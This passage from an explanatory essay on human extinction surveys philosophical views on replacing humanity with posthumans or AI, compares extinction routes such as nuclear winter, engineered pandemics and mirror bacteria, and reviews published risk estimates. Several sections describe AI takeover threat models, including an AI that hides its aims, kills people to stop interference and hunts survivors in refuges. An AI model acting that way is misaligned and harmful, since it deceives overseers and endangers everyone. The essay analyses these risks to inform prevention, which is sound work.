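His remaining worry is that we do not know what posthumans would value. Parents who plan a child's whole life often get it wrong, and here the "child" belongs to another species. One answer is that we already improve the lives of animals very different from ourselves, but those animals exist, and scientists can study what they prefer. Another answer, from Bostrom, is that we already value health, intelligence and long life, so we have good reason to want more of them. Rueda points out that Bostrom also says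 we cannot imagine posthuman abilities, any more than a chimpanzee can imagine ours. If so, we can hardly be confident about what would make a posthuman life go well. Posthumans might even find their own lives disappointing and decide to let something better replace them.

Rueda concludes that we have no duty to bring about our extinction, and that a full programme of posthuman evolution would be wrong. He discusses only genetic enhancement, and his objections apply differently to AI. A company could build artificial successors without enrolling the whole population in a breeding programme, which would avoid some of the harms he describes. The doubt about values is more serious with AI, because an AI would not even share our bodies or ancestry.

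### One replacement, judged three ways

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts opinions into three groups by how they judge the process of Going Extinct and the resulting state of Being Extinct.

On an **equivalence view**, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death it involves, so if everyone freely decided not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications, and still thinks a violent extinction would be horrendous.

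On a **further-loss view**, the absence of humanity is also bad. Parfit argued that the gap between 99 per cent of people dying and everyone dying is far greater than the gap between peace and 99 per cent dying, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole future. Some writers regret that many happy people would never live. Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that there could be 500 trillion of them if humanity lasted another ten million years. Others regret the loss of unfinished projects, such as a complete science, or of the only moral agents we know of.

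**Pro-extinctionists** think a world without humans would be better, either because life contains so much suffering or because people destroy so much of nature. Most of them still condemn killing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, for example, has the motto "May we live long and die out".

Torres applies these views mainly to an AI that kills everyone, an outcome that nearly all supporters of the views would condemn. The differences between the views are clearer in a gentler case. Suppose that over two centuries people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children. Conscious AIs with happier lives than ours look after the last humans, who die content in old age, and the AIs live on after them. The table changes one feature of this case at a time.

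| Case | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and painless, with happier successors | Not bad | Divided | The end of humans is welcome; opinions differ about the successors |
| The same, but with coercion | Bad, because of the coercion | The coercion is bad; supporters divide over the result | Most condemn the method but prefer the result |
| The same as the first, but the successors are unconscious | Not bad, provided nobody deceived the humans | Very bad for most | Good for those who care about suffering |
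| The same as the first, but with no successors | Not bad | Very bad | Good |

People who hold further-loss views disagree about the first case because they value different things. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible should welcome the change, since the successors are happier than we are. Someone who wants humanity to finish its science might not mind if machines finished it. But someone who thinks something specifically human is irreplaceable would see the same future as a terrible loss. Torres notes that some further-loss theories are pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*.

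Pro-extinctionists also disagree with each other. The philosopher David Benatar is an anti-natalist, and he argues that a life contains pain, while nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never started. By that reasoning, the happy AIs should not exist either if they can suffer at all. But someone could consistently think that human lives are too painful to create and that posthuman lives would be worth creating. Rueda cites the philosopher Ole Martin Moen's suggestion that radical enhancement could overcome this kind of pessimism.

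Coercion is the most worrying case. Torres reports an estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. If every possible happy life counts equally, even a one in a trillion trillion chance of creating that future would count as much as 10^34 lives, which is more than a trillion trillion times the present population. That arithmetic could seem to justify almost any treatment of people today. Many utilitarians would try to avoid this conclusion, for example by adopting firm rules against killing, but then they would no longer be simply adding up happiness.

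Real choices could also fall between free and forced. A review in The New Atlantis of four books on enhancement criticizes them for promising free choice while also suggesting that resistance is probably futile. If parents had only machine children because a biological child could never earn a living, nobody would have forced them, but it would be odd to call the result voluntary.

Equivalence views have an awkward result in the last two rows. They imply that once the last human has died peacefully, an empty planet, a planet of unconscious machines and a planet of happy people are equally acceptable. Further-loss views explain why most of us would care which one followed. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". He took the lost future seriously, though his judgement sounds absurdly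 harsh about people who merely stay childless.

Even a voluntary end might be painful to live through. Torres argues that people who knew they were the last would suffer in ways ordinary disasters do not cause, because they could not take comfort in the thought that life goes on. Benatar accepts that the final generation might be so miserable that it would be justified to have a few more children so that humanity could shrink gradually. Friendly successors could make the end easier for the last humans, or leave them feeling like animals in a zoo.

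### Taking our own side

The duty of self-extinction assumes that we should be impartial between species, and Bernard Williams disagreed. His essay "The Human Prejudice" imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who decide that the world would go better without us. If some humans were persuaded, Williams thought the right question to ask them would be which side they were on. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which our concern for other humans could be a mistake.

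Savulescu answered him in a 2009 essay on what we would owe to enhanced beings. In a passage quoted by Rueda, he writes that posthumans could have "better, longer lives", so we might have reason to create them "rather than continue the human line". If we value human lives for the thought and happiness in them, we should value lives with more of both at least as highly. Preferring our own species also looks uncomfortably like preferring our own race, which a racist could defend by asking the same question about which side you are on.

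Williams replied to the comparison between favoring humans and racism by arguing that racists usually support their preference with false claims about intelligence or character. They do so because "he is white" is not much of a reason by itself, whereas "she is a human being" works as a reason without further claims about her abilities. This is a fairly accurate description of how people think, but it doesn't show that they are right, since many people in the past needed no further reason to put their own tribe first.

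Family ties give a better defence of partiality. A mother can refuse to swap her son for a happier boy without believing that her son is superior, because her relationship with him gives her reasons that an impartial observer lacks. But this defence is weaker for distant generations, since nobody today has a relationship with a particular person who will be born in the year 3000. Family ties also extend to descendants with edited genes, so the defence counts more against replacement by AI than against slow genetic change.

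Nicholas Agar rejects radical enhancement because some experiences may be valuable for members of one species and worthless for members of another. If he is right, a woman who became posthuman might no longer care about the friendships and ambitions that had given her life meaning. That is a reason for her to refuse enhancement, but not a reason to think her posthuman life would be bad, because by Agar's own argument other things could be valuable for her then.

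The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that to value something is partly to want it to last, so anyone who values singing, jokes or friendship has a reason to regret a future without them. A Welsh speaker may similarly want Welsh to survive even if everyone could switch to a richer language. But successors might also sing and make friends, so Scheffler's argument gives us much more reason to want successors who carry on the things we love than to insist that they belong to *Homo sapiens*.

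Savulescu is right that belonging to our species does not make us better than everyone else, but it does not follow that we have a duty to disappear. People may keep their own way of life going without proving that it is the best one possible, as long as they do not mistreat others to do so. Humans may therefore refuse to be replaced, but this does not show that replacement would be bad if they freely chose it.

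### Are some opponents of extinction really in favour?

The subtitle of Torres's 2024 Truthdig article repeats Williams's question. The article makes an earlier version of Torres's charge that transhumanists and longtermists are mostly indifferent to the end of *Homo sapiens*. Its main evidence is a passage in which Toby Ord writes that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". It makes the same charge against Elon Musk, who calls himself a humanist but whose company Neuralink aims to connect brains to AI.

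Ord, one of those accused, says in *The Precipice* that he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, not because it is *Homo sapiens*. He concedes the factual part of the charge but denies that it is shameful. Greaves and MacAskill state their broad definition of humanity openly in their paper, so the article's accusation that it is "sneaky" is unfair to them. The venture capitalist Garry Tan, a supporter of effective accelerationism, has denied that it means replacing humans with robots.

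The article is right that the broad definition can mislead readers, but it also groups together people with very different views. Ord writes about humanity transforming itself over a very long future, while Larry Page, the Google co-founder, reportedly argued at a party in 2015 that digital minds should be free to take over. The case against Musk is even weaker, because someone with a brain implant can have ordinary human children.

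Torres's two articles do not fit together easily either. In the 2024 article, Torres opposes any posthumans replacing or marginalising our species within the next few centuries or millennia. But an equivalence theorist should find nothing bad in a painless and voluntary replacement. The best way to reconcile the articles is to say that an actual replacement would almost certainly be neither painless nor voluntary. This is more a prediction about companies and governments than a claim about the value of *Homo sapiens*.

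### Choosing an heir

Someone can oppose replacing humanity and still want a successor ready in case humans die out. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to preserve the species. They would create artificial successors only if a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses, made extinction likely. The successors would be humanoid robots that learned to imitate particular people, including their memories, manners and affections. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot take the place of her dying daughter.

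Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are. They think the robots would still save part of what extinction would destroy, because the robots could keep human knowledge and behave well towards one another. The robots might also try to restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us, though these beings would not be *Homo sapiens* because they would not share our ancestry. The robots' good behaviour is of doubtful value in itself, since nobody would be there to benefit from it. Their ability to bring back conscious life is a much better reason to build them.

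Somebody would also have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that billions of robots would be possible, and they ask whether the places should go to the young, to artists with rich inner lives or to people of outstanding moral character. A society made up only of highly moral people might not work, because it may sometimes need tough people. They do not think voting could settle whom to copy in an emergency. They propose a single vote to hand the decision to a machine learning system, which would choose the traits and the individuals with less bias than human experts.

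This proposal does not resolve the disagreement about what makes a good successor. Before the system can learn which traits to look for, its designers have to define "good" or give it examples, and people would disagree about those just as much. Lavazza and Vilaça also want the system to perform well on cases it has never seen, but there are no examples of successful robot societies to test it on. If it chose badly, the people who could have noticed the mistake would be dead. Torres objects to selecting our artificial descendants at all and calls it "digital eugenics".

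## How do these routes differ from nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters?

Very few disasters could kill everyone, though Lavazza and Vilaça want robot heirs ready in case a slow one does. A disaster would have to kill about 99.9995 per cent of today's 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 40,000, the cautious minimum viable population used earlier in discussing falling births.

*Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that European diseases killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas. A catastrophe that killed the same share of the world's population would leave 820 million people alive. It would take five more, each killing 90 per cent of the remaining people, to reduce the population below 40,000.

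The number of survivors is only a rough guide to whether the species would recover. Forty thousand people scattered across five continents in groups of twenty might never find each other, while a few thousand living together on good farmland could do well.

### Three defences

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three defences that a disaster has to get past. Prevention stops it from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps somebody alive if both have failed. They write the risk of extinction as

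p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends the species. If, to use invented numbers, c is 20 per cent, g is 10 per cent and e is 1 per cent, the risk of extinction is their product, 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. Halving any of the three would halve the risk, so money reduces the risk most when it is spent on whichever is cheapest to halve.

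Many things could kill a billion people, but far fewer could kill the last 40,000. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways in which that could happen:

- ubiquity: the danger is everywhere that people could be, like the radiation from a nearby exploding star
- vector: people carry the danger with them, like a virus
- agency: someone or something deliberately goes after the survivors
- habitat: the environment can no longer support people, for example because dust stops crops from growing for years
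- capability: society loses an ability that it needs in the long run, and dies out perhaps centuries later.

### Nuclear winter

A nuclear war could start with a false alarm or grow out of a conventional war. It could become global quickly, because a few people's orders can launch thousands of weapons. The blasts would kill people in and around the targets. The danger to everyone else is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out, and blocks sunlight for years.

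*Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The underlying model assumes that 4,400 warheads hit cities in seven countries, that the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and that countries stop trading food. Three or four years after the war, the world's crops would provide about 90 per cent fewer calories.

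Even so, roughly a billion of the model's 6.7 billion people would have food at the end of the second year, which is about 25,000 times the number needed for recovery. The worst harvests would come after that, but their severity would vary by region. Australia's wheat harvest would change little or even grow. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* reports that New Zealand's crop yields might fall by 8 to 61 per cent, depending on the war. New Zealand normally exports most of its food, so its people could probably eat even after a very bad harvest, as long as farmers could get fuel and spare parts.

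Some scientists think these models are too pessimistic. Reisner and colleagues, whom the same review cites, predict that less soot would form and less of it would spread. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report for the US Congress, considers countries at war more likely to use about half of their weapons than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number assumed in the 5 billion estimate. The report includes no new modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout. It finds that uncertainty builds up at every step from the fires to the famine.

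*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists are divided partly by employer over whether nuclear war would cause severe cooling. Those at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect it, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. That interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' results, but it does not show that they are wrong. Published studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send there. A United Nations panel expects to report on the question in 2027.

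Billions of lives may depend on who is right, but the risk of extinction depends on it much less, because even in the pessimistic model, about a billion people would still have food. A nuclear war would be more likely to end the species indirectly. Civilisation might never recover, and centuries later the survivors' descendants might die in a disaster that an advanced society could have prevented.

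### Diseases, natural and engineered

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's people. *Extinction of the human species* finds no credible account of how a natural disease could kill everyone by itself. Such a disease would have to reach almost every community and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected.

An engineered disease could be worse than a natural one, because its designers could combine dangerous features that seldom occur together in nature. The review describes two scenarios for the collapse of civilisation. In the "wildfire" scenario, one or more diseases spread so fast that supplies of food, water and power fail. In the "stealth" scenario, an infection causes no symptoms until most of humanity has it.

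A virus that stays hidden for a long time is more dangerous to isolated people than one that quickly makes its carriers ill. A research station at the South Pole gets no visitors for about eight months of the year. A virus that made people ill within two weeks could not reach it during that time, but one that stayed hidden for a year might arrive on the last plane before winter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that, to cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples.

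A virus that infects only humans needs people to spread it. As people die or isolate themselves, each case infects fewer others, and the epidemic may end before it reaches everybody. Attackers could release the virus again among the survivors, but they would have to find those survivors and avoid dying of the disease themselves.

### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would not need people in order to spread. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same set. *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) describes hypothetical bacteria built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely detect mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and the microbes that eat bacteria could not digest them properly.

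Mirror bacteria would grow slowly, because most natural sugars would have the wrong shape for them. But some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and Cooper and Sweere think these would be enough to sustain the bacteria in soil, fresh water and animal bodies. They also cite an experiment in which researchers could still detect mirror-image DNA a year after adding it to pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted about a day.

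Nobody knows how deadly an infection would be. The closest comparison is rare inherited disorders that disable one part of the immune system, some of which kill 40 per cent or more of patients despite intensive treatment. That is far below 99.9995 per cent, but people might be exposed repeatedly. If each exposure killed 40 per cent of those still alive, 24 exposures would reduce 8.2 billion people to fewer than 40,000. This calculation leaves out births and treatment, and assumes that survivors are no more resistant than those who died.

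There are good reasons for doubt. Mirror bacteria do not exist. Cooper and Sweere think scientists could plausibly make them within a few decades, but *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that some scientists doubt anyone could do it soon. Sweere also works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a charity set up to address this risk. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the immune system can make antibodies against some mirror-form molecules. At least two existing kinds of antibiotic should also work against mirror bacteria.

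Treatment could save people but not the rest of nature. *biological risk from the mirror world*, a forum post, suggests that in the best case humans might survive with a small number of protected crops and animals. If the warnings are right, mirror bacteria are the most plausible unintelligent cause of human extinction, because a refuge would have to keep them out permanently.

### Heat, darkness and impact

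Climate scientists expect the planet to warm by about 2.5 to 4°C each time carbon dioxide in the air doubles. *Extinction of the human species* also cites a model in which low clouds break up at 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's level, and their loss adds another 8°C. That concentration is about 2.2 doublings above the pre-industrial level of 280, so total warming would be about 14 to 17°C.

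Heat like that would make much of the tropics deadly for people outdoors and force farming to move thousands of kilometres, but land near the poles would probably remain habitable. Toby Ord and William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, while Kemp and colleagues argue that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored". These views can both be right. The uncertainty is a good reason to study the extreme cases, but nobody has described how warming alone would kill people in the coolest places.

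Large eruptions and impacts would threaten people mostly through cold and hunger. Researchers once thought that the Toba eruption in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped humans out, but more recent evidence makes this unlikely. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could end the species. Outpourings of lava that lasted hundreds of thousands of years helped cause three of the five great mass extinctions, but such slow events would give people time to move and adapt.

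The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across and is the leading explanation for the end of the dinosaurs. A similar impact today might kill everyone, though some scholars think a few groups would survive. Unlike the dinosaurs, people can store food, and astronomers have plotted the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

Nuclear war, eruptions and impacts all block sunlight, so the same places may be safest in each case. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* notes that southern islands might suffer less than the northern continents. It also cites an ice-core study in which about 60 per cent of 1,850 eruptions were in the Northern Hemisphere.

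### The same questions for enhancement and AI

According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, most harmful activities never grow large enough to threaten the species because people tend to spread things that help them and avoid things that hurt them. This defence does not work against genetic enhancement or uploading. A clinic that produced healthier children would attract more parents, and their satisfaction would make others more confident about using it.

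**Speciation** would start with many separate decisions by parents, so there would be no single event to prevent. It would spread through births and marriages, and governments would have many years to respond. The species would end only if every community that refused enhancement eventually accepted it, dwindled away or lost its land to posthumans.

**Uploading** could also spread by consent, and much faster, because adults could choose it for themselves. If uploads turned out to be unconscious, uploading would be what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a latent risk, in which many people do something harmful without knowing it. Their example is asbestos, which builders used widely before anyone realised that it made people ill. Doctors eventually traced the illnesses to asbestos, but an unconscious upload would never report a problem. People who refused to upload would avoid this mistake,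 but they might still lose their land or income to uploads that worked faster.

In the 2020 paper, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class **AI takeover** as an unseen risk, one that its makers do not foresee. They imagine an AI that improves itself unexpectedly and then kills people so that they cannot interfere. That label now looks out of date because AI companies have publicly discussed this danger for years. A takeover would be closer to what the paper calls an accident, like the escape of a virus from a laboratory whose staff knew it was dangerous.

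AI differs most from the other hazards in the last stage, because it could deliberately search for survivors and they cannot. An AI with the goal of leaving nobody to oppose it could look for heat from a bunker, read the plans for a refuge before it was built, or wait outside until the food ran out. Machines that covered the farmland or overheated the planet without targeting anyone would belong in the habitat class instead.

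**Gradual disempowerment** usually starts as a commons problem, in which each person or company gains from doing something that harms everybody if they all do it. A firm that refused to replace its staff with AI might go bankrupt without slowing the others down. As other firms replaced their staff, people would lose the ability to run their own economy or change its direction, which fits the capability class. Extinction would still require a further cause, such as people losing their farmland or having too few children.

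Sienicki and Sienicki's warning about separate barriers also applies to these three stages. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is very weak evidence about whether machines could find everyone in Greenland. Similarly, good evidence that soot cools the planet does not show that the last farmers in Tasmania would starve.

The table compares the routes. The last column assumes that the species does end, however unlikely that is.

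| Route | Speed | Warning | Does anything pursue survivors? | Do refuges help? | Can people reverse it? | Does anyone want it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Days of war, then about ten years of cold | Minutes to months | No | Yes, with enough food | The sky clears, but civilisation may not recover | Almost nobody | Many plants and animals |
| Engineered pandemic | Months to years | Weeks, or none if it spreads silently | Only if attackers release it again | Yes, if sealed in time | Yes, if enough people survive | A few fanatics | Nearly all other life |
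| Mirror bacteria | Perhaps years to decades | Long before they exist, but little after release | No, but they could be almost everywhere | Only while sealed | Almost certainly not | Almost nobody | A much poorer natural world |
| Extreme climate change | Decades to centuries | Decades | No | Yes, near the poles | Only slowly | People want the fuel, not the result | Heat-tolerant life |
| Supervolcano | Days or weeks, then years of cold | Possibly weeks to years | No | Yes, with enough food | The sky clears | Nobody | Most other life |
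| Large asteroid | Hours, then years of darkness | Years, if astronomers find it | No | Yes, with enough food | The sky clears | Almost nobody | Small animals, seeds and microbes |
| Speciation | Centuries to hundreds of thousands of years | Generations | No, unless posthumans turn hostile | Yes, for communities that refuse | Yes, while unedited people remain | Some transhumanists | Our descendants |
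| Uploading | Centuries, or decades if nearly everyone joins | Years | No, but uploads may compete for land | Yes, for communities that refuse | Not for people already scanned destructively | Some transhumanists | Uploads, conscious or not |
| AI takeover | Possibly days to years | Perhaps none, if the AI hides its aims | Possibly | Very little | Not once machines have secure control | Very few people | Machines, conscious or not |
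| Gradual disempowerment | Decades to centuries | Decades, but easy to ignore | No, but machines may take the land | Yes, if people keep land | Yes, while people can replace the machines | Many want each step, few want the result | Machines and their economy |

What would remain after human extinction depends on the cause. If a pandemic killed everyone, forests and whales would survive, and another intelligent species might evolve in many millions of years. An AI takeover might instead leave an advanced civilisation with no living things. Someone who cares mainly about nature could therefore reasonably fear a takeover more, while someone who counts conscious machines as heirs might fear a pandemic more.

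### Twenty-five years and four months

Genetic change is slow because edited children must grow up before they can have children of their own. If a generation takes 25 years, parents who edit their embryos in 2050 will not have edited grandchildren until about 2075. People worried about the results can therefore observe the first generation before the second is born.

AI changes much faster. METR measures this change by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used METR's figures to estimate that this length was doubling about every four months. Suppose a system can do 16-hour tasks when a child is conceived. If the trend continues, the length would double seven times in 28 months. The child would then be about 19 months old, and the system could do tasks that take a person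 about 2,000 hours, or a working year.

The trend cannot continue for a whole human generation. Twenty-five years would contain 75 doublings, so a task that takes a person one hour would become one that takes far longer than the age of the universe. Most of the tasks also involve software, and a system that can write a large program on its own may still be unable to run a mine or win a war. Still, the figures show how much AI can change before a genetic programme has produced any results.

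Lawmaking is slow compared with recent progress in AI. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force about 40 months later. At the recent pace, the length of the longest task AI can manage would double ten times in that period, making it about a thousand times longer. A law on embryo editing that took as long would come into force before the first edited children started school.

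Sienicki and Sienicki describe this problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. The formula cannot give a real number because nobody has a common unit for measuring the two, and a widening gap is not always dangerous if people start with plenty of control to spare. The formula does show why good rules can become inadequate without anyone changing them, since a limit that safely contained last year's agents may not contain more capable ones.

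### Safeguards for each route

Responding after a large asteroid hits would do little, because the damage is global almost at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend the money on finding and deflecting asteroids and on securing food. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, so the remaining defences are stored food and crops that can grow in the cold. Both would also help after a nuclear war, but prevention is much more promising there because people control the weapons. Better protection against false alarms could prevent a war, and arms reductions would limit the number of fires if one occurred.

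The most useful measures against disease are early detection and restrictions on who can make dangerous organisms. Refuges could help with the last stage, though experts disagree about how much. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Beckstead, who thinks new shelters would add little because submarine crews and isolated peoples already exist, and Jebari, who wants permanently staffed underground refuges. Submarine crews depend on ports for food, so they are a poor substitute for a community that can feed itself for decades.

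No single place would be a good refuge from everything. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on nuclear war, eruptions, impacts, pandemics and the loss of electricity, and found that Australia was resilient in the widest range of scenarios. This is not a firm ranking, because the method partly counts how often other researchers mention a country. The review also found that useful features can conflict. An island can close its borders to a virus, but it may run out of medicines and machine parts if ships stop coming.

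Mirror bacteria call almost exclusively for prevention, and the safest policy is not to make them. Scientists could make them depend on an artificial nutrient, so that any that escaped by accident would starve. But Cooper and Sweere point out that someone else could deliberately reverse that change or build a version without it. They report roughly 70 recorded cases between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to dangerous germs, most of them accidents. Doctors can usually contain a rare escape of an ordinary germ, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be permanent.

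Developers and governments also have to stop an AI takeover early, with the tests, limits and shutdown powers already described. A bunker full of grain could keep people alive through ten dark years, but it would be a poor defence against an AI that knew where it was. It could still save the species if the AI depended on power stations run by people and stopped working soon after its attack. A settlement on Mars would protect people from anything confined to the Earth, but an AI able to build rockets could follow them.

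Gradual disempowerment leaves more time, so people can concentrate on keeping the ability to change their minds. A government might require every power company to run its network without AI for one week a year, to test whether anybody still knew how. Like a farmland reserve, such a drill would be easy to cut because it would cost money every year and show no benefit until something went wrong.

It is less clear what people should be protected from in the case of enhancement. Nearly everyone wants to stop an asteroid, but many transhumanists would object to a policy meant to keep *Homo sapiens* unchanged. Both sides could still agree to protect people who refuse enhancement. Clinics could also store unedited sperm, eggs and embryos so that a later generation could undo a mistake. This would work only while there were still people or artificial wombs to carry the embryos.

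Destructive uploading needs a different rule, because the person scanned cannot return. Most people have had their children by 50. A minimum age of 50 would therefore keep the species going even if everyone later chose to upload, though it would not save those individuals if uploading killed them.

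## How likely is each route, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Humans have survived asteroids, eruptions and natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, so we can put an upper limit on the risk these hazards pose. We have no such record for nuclear weapons, AI or gene editing, so estimates of their risk depend mostly on judgement.

### What 200,000 years of survival shows

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the age of our species. If natural causes carry a constant risk of extinction μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

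P(survival) = e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about 10 per cent. At 1 in 14,000, it would be below one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The genus *Homo* has survived for about 2 million years, and the same reasoning lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

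Only a species that survived can look back at its own record, so our record might just show that we were lucky. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that humans had to pass a further step, such as inventing writing or science, before they could study their past. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 and the step normally took a million years, the rare species that passed it would typically have done so within about 1,000 years, because the slower ones would have died out first. Their scientists would find a much shorter record than ours. In this model, allowing for luck weakens the limits by less than a factor of two.

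The reasoning fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to appear, because every surviving species would then see a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this fixed timetable is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe.

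The same method gives almost no information about new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so the 10 per cent test rules out only risks above about 2.8 per cent a year. At a risk just below that, the species would have about a 94 per cent chance of going extinct within a century. A machine that nobody has built yet has no track record, so the method can't rule out any level of risk.

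Some human-made risks may exceed the natural limit. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 ended the species, his lower figure would give a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year. That is more than four times the highest annual natural risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider compatible with the record.

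*Extinction of the human species* reports risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that the limit does not account for how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Air travel, for example, could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but note that modern conditions would have to make natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous for its extinction risk to reach 1 in 1,000 a year.

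### The published estimates

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, who helped to calculate the natural limit, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from each hazard over the hundred years from 2021. He put asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together at 1 in 10,000, close to the limit from the record of the genus *Homo*. He put climate change at 1 in 1,000 and unaligned AI at 1 in 10. *Extinction of the human species* describes the AI figure as a likelihood of extinction, but Ord's figure also includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

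The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular hazards, and others were "superforecasters", who had predicted events accurately over periods of up to about two years. They debated in teams, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. A correct forecast of extinction by 2100 could never be rewarded, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

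AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveys people who publish at AI conferences. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more.

| Source | Date of the forecasts | Period | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of catastrophic risk experts | 2008 | To 2100 | Extinction from any cause | 19% |
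| Ord | 2020 | 2021–2120 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | About 17% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 1% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | To 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 20% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 9% |
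| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | No deadline in most versions | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |

The tournament and AI Impacts figures are medians. The tournament's totals come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. The next table compares the hazards, but Ord's column uses his wider outcome and a longer period.

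| Hazard | Ord | Tournament experts | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | About 17% | 6% | 1% |

AI comes first in every column, but the order of the other two hazards changes. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. The experts' figure for pandemics is especially uncertain because only seven biorisk experts completed the final round of the survey on pathogens, which the organisers ran separately because they worried about spreading dangerous information.

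The superforecasters' median forecasts for the three hazards add up to less than half of their 1 per cent total. Other causes may explain some of the difference, but medians need not add up to the median total even when each person's own forecasts add up.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, at 4 per cent against about 2 per cent, but they thought AI about five times as likely to end the species. Dividing each extinction figure by the matching figure for killing a tenth of humanity gives a rough chance that such a disaster would leave almost nobody alive, which is 18 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the figure for AI is higher because AI could deliberately hunt for survivors. Even 2 per cent looks high for nuclear war, because a billion people would still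 have food in the most pessimistic famine model.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and published the results in 2024. It asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to work out why. Those who were worried gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Neither side moved much towards the other.

### How the tournament's forecasts have turned out

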